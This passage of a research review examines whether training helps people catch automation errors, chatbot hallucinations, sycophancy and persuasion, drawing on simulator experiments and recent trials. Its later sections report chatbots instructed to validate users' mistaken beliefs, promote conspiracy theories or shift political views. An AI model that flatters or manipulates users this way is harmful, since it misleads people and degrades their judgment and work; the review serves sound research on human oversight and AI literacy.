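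In the two longer sessions, the experimenters also measured how much students trusted the aid and how thoroughly they checked it. An early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap lasted the whole session. They kept checking the aid even after they trusted it again, so measuring trust alone would have suggested that the effect of the failure had faded.

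Lee and See's account of trust predicts that people check less after a long run of correct output. Manzey and colleagues expected the same, but the length of the run did not significantly affect how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. Among students who had not seen a failure, fewer were misled after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though the numbers are too small to conclude much from this. Two hours may be too short to produce the kind of complacency that builds up over months.

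The experiment doesn't show whether people need to be fooled to learn. Presumably some students accepted the early wrong diagnosis and then saw that the fault was still there, while others caught the error straight away. Manzey and colleagues don't compare the two groups. Komissarov's argument for exposing learners to failures depends on their being fooled, but given these results, watching the machine fail may be enough.

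The authors also don't report how often each group rejected correct diagnoses, so greater suspicion could explain part of why the students who had seen a failure were misled less often. But those students also checked more, and the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, which suggests some gain in d′ as well.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) appears to report the same experiment. The 88 students, the four groups and the results all match, so the conference paper doesn't count as a replication. It adds that students had to pass a 45-minute practical test before taking part. This might help explain why only 20.4% of the students who hadn't seen AFIRA fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 43% of the aided students in the first experiment and 74% in Bahner and colleagues' study. Because the rates differ this much on nearly the same simulator,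 they are a poor guide to how often people would be misled elsewhere.

### Why warnings fade

Everyone in the Berlin experiments received a warning, and many ignored it within hours. Research on cruise control suggests one reason. In *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, people drove 56 km of highway three times over six weeks with the same adaptive cruise control, a system that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. One group had read a correct description of the system's problems, another had read one that left problems out, and a third had read one that included problems that never occurred.

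Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their understanding of the system. Drivers given the correct description trusted the system more and more, while those whose description had left out real problems trusted the same system less and less. The experiment measured beliefs and trust rather than whether drivers caught failures, but it suggests that a warning lasts longer if experience confirms it. A lesson on hallucinations might similarly fade if someone then goes weeks without noticing one.

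### The case against training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a widely cited review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is much more pessimistic. It states that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. It reports that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

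Manzey also worked on the experiments in which failures during training helped, and the two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Failures in training reduced the problem in both experiments, but 18.2% of Bahner and colleagues' students still failed to notice a fault after training with missed alarms, and 2 of 44 students in the 2012 experiment followed a wrong diagnosis despite having met one earlier. The word "simple" also matters, because ordinary practice with a reliable system consists mostly of watching it work, which gives people little reason to check it. The students who improved had met failures that the experimenters arranged and that the students could recognise as failures.

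Ordinary experience can leave pilots unprepared for automation failures. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots handled ice on an aircraft with a decision aid. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but wrong advice led to worse decisions than having no aid, because pilots followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research indicating that pilots need better training in how autopilots behave, especially in unusual situations. Trials have since found that faulty chatbot advice can mislead doctors too.

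Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency largely to attention, and they found it when people had several tasks to attend to at once. This may limit what a tinkerer can learn. Someone probing a chatbot is usually doing nothing else and is looking for mistakes. When the same person uses the chatbot to finish a report before a meeting, checking competes with everything else they have to do. They could be very good at finding errors while tinkering and still miss them while working on the report.

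### From a control room to a chatbot

The three experiments with detailed results recruited 168 engineering students, about three-quarters of them men. They earned between €40 and €70 for a few hours' work, and no real spacecraft depended on them. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which normally develop over months or years had to develop within a couple of hours. In a real job, people might become more complacent because they have longer to get used to the machine, or more careful because mistakes have consequences.

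The simulator also gave people feedback on their mistakes. If a student sent the wrong repair order, the fault remained, usually with a warning light to show it. Chatbot users often get no such signal, so tinkering would resemble the Berlin training only if they found out afterwards which answers were wrong.

The manual group succeeded on the fault that misled so many others, which suggests that most of the misled students knew enough to diagnose it without the aid. Failures in training got people to use knowledge they already had, but nothing in these experiments suggests that failures can supply knowledge people lack. A person who has seen a chatbot get tax law wrong may become more careful about tax questions but still not know which of its next ten answers is false. To find out, they would need a source to check the answers against and the time to check them.

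Most diagnoses on the simulator took only two to four clicks to verify, but students still checked less thoroughly when a fault was more complicated. In the first 2012 experiment, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest, which required them to try out changes to the system as well as read its gauges. Checking a chatbot's summary of a long report can mean reading the report, so people would probably skip much more of the checking.

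Errors were also fairly common in training. AFIRA missed two of the ten faults that Bahner and colleagues gave the experience group, a far higher failure rate than the best current models have on easy questions. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* applies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusions to overseeing AI and warns that people monitor systems less actively as they become more reliable. If so, ordinary use would teach people even less about chatbots' failures as chatbots improve, because users would meet fewer failures and watch less closely for them.

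Deliberately exposing people to failures could fill that gap. Van Paassen (2024) argues that workplaces will still need training with simulated failures when they introduce AI. The Berlin experiments support this for failures that people can recognise and know how to check. For a chatbot, the training would have to include omitted facts and undeserved praise as well as invented citations.

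## Trials of teaching people to catch false answers

People who ask a chatbot a question often don't know how to check the answer, unlike the students in the Berlin experiments. Several research groups have tried to teach students and other lay people to catch false answers, some with a text to read and others with guided practice on a chatbot. Only a few of their trials recorded both how often people accepted bad answers and how often they rejected good ones.

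### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen students, chosen at random, received the full text, which covered how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, its main limitations (with screenshots of real mistakes) and how to write prompts. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT, which took 0.9 minutes.

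Everyone then worked through eight maths puzzles from a competition for students four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students who rejected the solution chose from four other answers, so anyone who rejected a correct solution couldn't get the puzzle right.

The taught group accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the taught group also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1% in the control group, and that difference was statistically significant. The table counts each rejection as a flag.

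| Group | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction only | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Full text | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The last two columns are an illustrative calculation from the group averages, not Puppart and Aru's own result. On these figures, the taught students were more willing to reject ChatGPT's solutions but only half as good at telling wrong ones from right ones. If the text had made them more suspicious without changing their ability to tell the two apart (d′), they would have rejected about 65% of the wrong solutions rather than 51%.

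The sample is too small to conclude that the text made anyone's judgment worse. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points in over-reliance to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains their result, because aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But if aversion were the only cause, the expected fall would be about 21 points, which is within that range, so aversion remains a possible explanation.

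Many students apparently couldn't solve the puzzles themselves. After rejecting a wrong solution, they chose the right answer 22 of the 69 times, when guessing among the four options would have produced about 17 right answers. But some errors took no mathematical skill to spot. One solution gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still used its answer. Students who spent longer on wrong solutions rejected more of them, but the same was true of right solutions, so taking time seems to have gone with doubt in general rather than with better judgment.

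The taught students felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not about its limitations, which they may already have known.

Some earlier texts did better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In another they cite, by Morrill and Noetel (2023), five minutes of reading reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which implies a higher d′. Explanation alone can therefore help in some conditions, but Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as ChatGPT.

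### General warnings and specific ones

Chatbots often come with a brief warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this warning with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

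This doesn't show whether the warning helps people spot errors. The researchers made every case ambiguous, so the advice wasn't clearly wrong. The warning also couldn't reduce the students' reliance on the advice by much, because they gave it only about half the weight that people typically give advice in similar experiments.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this trial and related research, and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it describes, Spearing and colleagues found that discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims it had generated. In another, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic questions and numerical estimates. A permanent disclaimer reduced over-reliance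 in some conditions but, according to Blanchard and colleagues, generally didn't make reliance more appropriate. Puppart and Aru describe the same experiment more favourably, saying that disclaimers reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Blanchard and colleagues are more hopeful about describing to people where a model tends to fail. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three domains.

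Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried this approach with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. They recruited 20 people from their own network of doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants decided, for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, whether they would use the model to answer it. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating when the model would fail.

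Accuracy rose overall but fell sharply on some topics. It went from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied some descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Because everyone took the lesson and saw the same questions twice, part of the overall gain could come from seeing the questions again.

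Participants made these predictions before seeing the model's answers. Skill at such predictions could help a person decide when to use another source, but it is different from spotting a false answer a chatbot has already given. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, teaching people the same descriptions did not improve how accurately they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues consider that measure misleading, because a person can be right to distrust the model and still not know the answer.

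Lessons of this kind also work only if the failures follow a pattern. Stringham and colleagues sorted school maths problems by the skill they required, and looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model, had only one, accounting for 11.2%. Someone who learned to avoid GPT-4o for that skill would still be unprepared for almost nine-tenths of its errors on these problems.

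### Two hours of guided practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why their answers can be wrong, then discussed common problems in chatbots' responses. They then practised with a chatbot in small groups. For each exercise, they received a goal and a prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory response, tried it, judged the result and, if necessary, revised the prompt or continued the conversation.

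Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who hadn't each solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Every problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% | Yes |
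| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% | No |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | Yes |
| d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones | 0.53 | 0.28 | No |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 | Yes |

Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging the chatbot's answers. Poor prompts mostly led to poor answers, and the workshop group's judgments of whether an answer was correct depended more on the quality of the prompt.

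The d′ in the table measures how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, not true answers from false ones, and the evidence that it improved is weak. Pupils' use of follow-up questions changed much more. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it, rather than simply making pupils better at noticing. That would still be useful, since a pupil who suspects that an answer is inadequate gains little without asking further questions.

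When pupils who hadn't attended the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4.3 points lower than when they kept it. There was no such drop among pupils who had attended. People who tinker with a prompt without knowing which parts matter can make the output worse, and may not realise that their change was responsible.

The workshop classes were chosen by timetable rather than at random, so the groups may have differed in science ability. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues didn't test whether pupils could verify facts with other sources or detect sycophancy. A pupil who has learned to improve vague prompts might still accept a confident false answer to a precise prompt.

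The pupils' answers to questionnaires were a poor guide to what they did. One questionnaire covered their attitudes to generative AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and considered its answers reliable. Scores on it had almost no correlation with final scores on the science problems (0.01) and didn't reliably predict whether pupils accepted poor prompts or asked follow-up questions. A questionnaire about how pupils monitor their own thinking was no more predictive (0.04). Nobody had formally validated the AI questionnaire for this age group, and Clerc and colleagues cite an earlier study by Abdelghani and colleagues that did find links between self-reports and behaviour. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about any trial that measures AI literacy only through self-ratings.

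*Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (Ognibene, Theophilou and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot that relied on surveys before and after a lesson. About 30 high-school students tried to create a natural educational conversation with ChatGPT and found it difficult. They then learned some prompting strategies and tried again, with better results. Having students struggle before they are taught resembles productive failure.

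Afterwards, the students better understood ChatGPT's limitations, including its unreliability, and felt less negative about AI. But the researchers didn't test whether the students could catch errors. Better prompting and warmer feelings about AI could even make students check less, because they would get more good answers and have less reason to doubt the bad ones.

### Checking facts but not sources

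In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues compared students' knowledge of hallucinations with how they dealt with them. The participants were 19 high-school students on a college-level summer course in 2025. Before the lesson, all of them agreed that language models can produce false information.

The lesson lasted two and a half hours and included some tinkering. Students tried different prompts to work out when each model's training data ended, and they used a model to generate disinformation. The software for their assignments also let them switch models, write system prompts and adjust how randomly the model chose words.

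Before and after the lesson, the students did two tasks that often lead models to hallucinate. They had to answer questions about recent events, such as whether Beyoncé had performed in Chicago on her latest tour, and find ten links supporting one side of a debate.

| | Recent events | Finding sources |
|---|---|---|
| Students who could describe the relevant cause of hallucinations | 1 before, 16 after | 3 before, 18 after |
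| Students who submitted unchecked answers or nonexistent sources | 9 before, 1 after | 7 before, 4 after |

Students' knowledge improved greatly for both tasks, but their behaviour improved much more for questions about recent events than for the other task. Three of the four students who submitted nonexistent sources after the lesson had checked their answers about recent events. They had become careful about one kind of failure but not another, like the Berlin students who learned to watch for missed alarms but not wrong diagnoses.

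Feedback may explain the difference. The class reviewed the answers about recent events after the first attempt, so students who had trusted a model found out it was wrong. Four of them switched to web search for that reason, and one wrote, "Last time, LLM lied to me". The students didn't get immediate feedback on their links. Effort probably mattered too, because searching the web for a fact takes about as long as asking a chatbot, whereas opening ten links is tedious.

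The study was small and had no control group. The second test also had two questions about recent events instead of four, which gave students fewer chances to submit an unchecked answer. But the first test suggested that knowing a model's training data has an end date is only loosely connected to checking its answers. Of the 18 students who hadn't mentioned the end date, 11 looked beyond the model for answers, while the one student who had mentioned it did not.

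Students also checked answers more often when the wording suggested doubt. In the first test, they checked 3 of the 16 answers that a model stated outright, 3 of the 6 that hinted at gaps in its knowledge, and 3 of the 4 that recommended checking. Relying on such wording is risky because most of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined contained no expression of doubt.

### Practice with and without feedback

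Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the value of feedback directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which reports four experiments where people discussed difficult questions with a chatbot. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot and could change their answers.

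The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students found out the right answer after each conversation. The second experiment used the same procedure, but students got no feedback.

With feedback, people learned to follow a chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right, so repeated use alone had taught them nothing useful about which chatbot to trust.

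The difficulty of the questions helps explain this. In a pretest, other students got 47% right, about as good as guessing, so people couldn't easily tell from the conversations that a chatbot was misleading them. The setting resembled what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment. People also tended to trust the chatbot at first, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors.

Even the people who got feedback mostly learned which chatbot to trust, rather than which answers to trust. Jones and colleagues found limited evidence that chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones, and only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Judging a chatbot as a whole works well if it is always right or always wrong. But most chatbots are right most of the time, so people who got accurate feedback would learn to trust them and might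 still accept the next false answer.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) comes closer to testing tinkering. In its experiment, 234 people recruited online worked with an AI system that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants judged each review themselves, saw the AI's verdict with the ten most influential words highlighted, and then made a final decision. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it, and the AI classified eight of the ten reviews correctly in each set.

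In between, three of the four groups spent eight reviews "debugging" the AI. They corrected the highlighting, decided whether the verdict was right, and immediately learned what they had missed. The control group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback.

Debugging didn't help. The table shows what the debugging groups did when the AI disagreed with their first answer.

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
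|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Rejected the AI's verdict when it was right | 62% | 70% |

Before the training, people rejected right and wrong verdicts at almost the same rate. Afterwards, they rejected more of the right ones, and their overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. Some of this decline may be unrelated to debugging. The changes didn't differ significantly between the four groups, and people may have been tired, since the session averaged 51 minutes instead of the 30 the researchers had expected.

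Two things could explain why feedback didn't improve their judgment. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews in the debugging exercise but only a fifth of those in the test, so the exercise made people think it failed more often than it did. Fake reviews are also hard to recognise, so learning that one verdict was wrong may not help a person recognise the next wrong one. Students on the Berlin simulator, by contrast, could refute a wrong diagnosis by reading the right gauges. The result may not apply to chatbots, because the AI was an older text classifier that people couldn't question.

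### Whether practice beats explanation

The French workshop produced better results than the Estonian text, but that doesn't show that practice works better than explanation. The workshop lasted almost 30 times as long as the reading, and it included explanation as well as practice. The French test was also closer to what pupils had learned. They practised judging and revising prompts, and the test measured whether they did so, while the Estonian students read about chatbots in general and then had to find errors in mathematical reasoning.

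None of these trials gave two groups the same explanation and let only one of them practise. Studies of interactive lessons about how models work don't show whether practice helps people catch false answers either. *PatchLens* (2026) compared two interactive tools, so everyone got some hands-on experience, and it tested their understanding of how models generate text rather than their ability to catch false answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a model's training rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did.

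The case for guided practice is therefore strongest for habits such as asking follow-up questions and checking facts. There is little evidence that practice makes people better at telling false answers from true ones, and what they learn may not carry over to another task. Feedback seems to matter more than whether people learn by reading or by practice, but He and colleagues' results suggest that feedback isn't enough when people can't identify what made an answer wrong.

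Training can improve d′ when there are visible signs to learn. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts studied 50 AI-generated images with typical flaws and seven real ones. Their d′ for telling AI-generated images from real ones rose by 0.36, with no significant change in c. But unlike an image with a distorted hand, an invented date has no visible sign that it is false.

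A fair comparison would give two groups the same explanation and equal time, with one group practising on a chatbot while the other studied worked examples. Both groups would then judge a set of answers, including some on subjects neither had covered, and researchers would compare how well each group told right answers from wrong ones (d′).

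## Trials on flattery and manipulation

People flattered by a chatbot are rarely corrected and may not want to be, whereas someone who repeats an invented date may eventually hear that it is wrong. Researchers who study flattery and manipulation therefore mostly measure how far a chatbot moves people's opinions, and some also ask whether people noticed.

### Pleasant conversations and missing feedback

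Many people choose a flattering chatbot over the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When choosing which to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging chatbot tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

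The appeal lasted through repeated use. The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. People with the affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. Lee and See described how trust grows as people watch a machine get things right. Here trust seems to have grown because the conversations felt good, which isn't evidence that the advice was right.

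In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends after a single conversation. They still trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers more highly. In the version published in *Science*, these effects held after the researchers accounted for people's prior familiarity with AI.

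A chatbot can flatter users without saying anything false, so checking its facts may not help. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain why with a guessing game devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Players learn that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and have to work out what the rule is. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" when the real rule is broader, such as any three increasing numbers. If a player asks a chatbot for another example and it offers 8-10-12, the example is correct, but it fits both the player's guess and the real rule.

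Suppose also that the narrow rule allows 10 sets of numbers, the broad rule allows 100, and the player starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the chatbot picked examples at random from the sets the real rule allows, any particular example would have a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule but only a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. A player who assumes random examples should therefore favour the narrow rule by 10 to 1 after one example and by 100 to 1 after two, which means 91% and then 99% confidence in the wrong rule. The examples are true and the player's reasoning is sound, except for the assumption that the chatbot chose the examples at random. Batista and Griffiths tested a version of the game on 557 people, and flattering feedback raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the rule.

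People can also like a chatbot that manipulates them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots shifted beliefs substantially in both directions. People whose chatbot promoted the conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative than people whose chatbot debunked it did, and they reported more trust in AI. A later correction reversed the effect on their beliefs, so they could learn from feedback, but they needed someone else to provide it.

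### Novices with an agreeable assistant

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice sycophancy when it damages their work. They gave 24 undergraduates two small machine-learning programs to fix, each with four planted errors. One program predicted people's income and the other predicted the quality of wine. The students knew the basics of machine learning, and 21 had taken or were taking an introductory course on it.

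Each student fixed one program with a more sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, in varying order. Before starting, students wrote down what they thought was wrong. During the conversation, a separate model identified any misconceptions in their questions and passed them to the chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate the student's beliefs, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected the misconceptions. Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed.

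| | Less sycophantic chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement, where 100% means fixing every planted error | 49.3% | 4.8% |
| Share of working time spent over-relying on the chatbot | 3% | 47.4% |

The students asked both chatbots a similar number of misconceived questions and relied on both about equally often, but the chatbots' responses differed. One student asked a misconceived question, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several rounds trying to make the code run.

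Afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Only seven described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot just approving their ideas. The other five noticed different things, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. Students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment.

The students got some feedback from their program's performance scores, and they felt they had made less progress with the more sycophantic chatbot. But several blamed their own prompts. One student thought the poor result came from asking uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot hadn't offered alternatives because nobody had asked for any. Tinkerers could easily make the same mistake. Someone who has learned that wording matters can readily blame a bad answer on the prompt, and may keep rewording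 it instead of doubting the chatbot when it agrees with them.

Having seen sycophancy before didn't reliably help either. In the interviews, 12 students described chatbots outside the experiment that changed their answers to agree with the user, but only four of them were among the seven who had spotted it in the experiment. The student who blamed uninformed questions also said an agreeable tone was a reason to take a chatbot's claims "with a grain of salt".

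Students who used chatbots more in everyday life were harmed less by sycophancy. Bo and colleagues asked students how confident they were in 12 statements about each program, and scored the answers from −100 (certain and wrong) to 100 (certain and right). Their estimates imply that the more sycophantic chatbot lowered the final score by about 22 points among lighter users but by only about 4 among heavier ones. Yet heavier users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy. The study had only 24 students, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that habits such as asking for alternatives might protect people who don't notice sycophancy.

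The contrast between the experiment's two chatbots was larger than people would meet in ordinary use. One chatbot was instructed to validate students' beliefs, and the other had help from a model with access to the solutions. The difference in accuracy also depended on students revealing their beliefs. When Bo and colleagues gave the chatbots open-ended questions, such as what a particular setting does, the answers didn't differ significantly in accuracy.

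*Ask don't tell*, by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, found that turning a statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A user who writes "Is the model overfitting?" instead of "I think the model is overfitting" gives the chatbot less to agree with. A tinkerer could discover this technique. It helps prevent flattery, but a person could adopt it without getting any better at recognising flattery.

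People usually need a point of comparison to recognize sycophancy, and an ordinary chatbot may not provide one. In the user studies for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people's ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between an unmodified chatbot and two deliberately sycophantic versions. This may be because the unmodified chatbot was already quite sycophantic. People who have only used chatbots like that may mistake the chatbots' agreeableness for neutrality.

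In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, about 1,500 people made choices in 30 tasks, and advice from a measurably sycophantic model made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer. The model's advice also tended to bring people's choices closer together. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't, on average, drive their choices apart. Someone who learned to dismiss every agreeable chatbot would therefore under-rely on AI and lose useful advice.

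### Labels that change people's opinion of the chatbot

A warning can help people recognise sycophancy, which most of Bo and colleagues' students failed to do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether recognising sycophancy also helps people resist it. They analysed results from 2,610 people who had experienced a personal conflict, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. Each person discussed the conflict over eight turns with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified.

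One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The basic banner said only that the chatbot was an AI and not human. The sycophancy banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each group differed from the group with no label, measured in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is conventionally small.

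| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief in being in the right | Intention to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No significant change | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophancy | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Sycophancy and its harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two explicit warnings significantly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, including how objective they thought it was. Neither significantly changed how right people felt or whether they meant to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. The warnings also didn't change how understood and cared for people felt. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, which a warning to think critically doesn't change. They also cite earlier research which found that flattery from other humans influences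 people even when they recognise it as insincere.

The gap between recognition and resistance is less certain than the title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to call a benefit negligible only if they could rule out one as large as 0.15. They couldn't rule out benefits of 0.19 and 0.20 from the two explicit warnings on people's belief in being right. The changes in perception were small too, between 0.11 and 0.18. The experiment rules out a large benefit from the labels, but not a slight weakening of the chatbot's influence.

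According to Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) similarly found that warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions.

People can also resist flattery without recognizing it. The heavier users in Bo and colleagues' experiment seem to have resisted the sycophancy somewhat without being any better at noticing it. If a trial only asked people whether a chatbot had flattered them, researchers would therefore miss some of the benefits of experience, and could conclude that a lesson protects people when it doesn't.

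People may also look for the wrong signs. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025), in which sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one-sided facts. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

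Open praise may even make people wary. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it shifted its position toward the user's. People trusted the chatbot less when it did both, but more when it shifted its position in a neutral tone. Someone who practises on a chatbot that praises them effusively might learn to spot such praise and still be misled by a calm chatbot that leaves out every fact on the other side.

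### A short message against persuasion

A different warning had a much larger effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their views on a political topic, had at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change those views, and then answered the same questions again. Before the conversation, some read a warning of fewer than 60 words that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

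In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%, with an uncertainty range of about 37% to 60%. General trust in AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

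The effect is smaller in points than "half" might suggest. Without a warning, people moved an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale toward the chatbot's side, though this varied widely between topics. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced that movement by about 2 points. The second experiment also tested a warning that specified the position the chatbot would argue for, and it worked no better than the general warning.

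Two differences might explain why this message worked better than the sycophancy labels. First, it warned people about selective information, the feature that moved attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. Second, Orchinik and Rand's chatbots nearly always argued against the participant's initial view, so people could resist by keeping that view, whereas resisting a flatterer requires them to doubt their own opinion while the chatbot supports it. No experiment here separates these explanations.

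It is also unclear whether the message improved people's judgment or just made them harder to persuade. Every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so a person who ignored everything a chatbot said about politics would have done very well. General trust in AI held steady, which suggests that the message didn't cause blanket distrust, but people might still have trusted AI with recipes and ignored it on housing. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that they didn't test persuasion toward accurate or beneficial conclusions. They also chose topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake.

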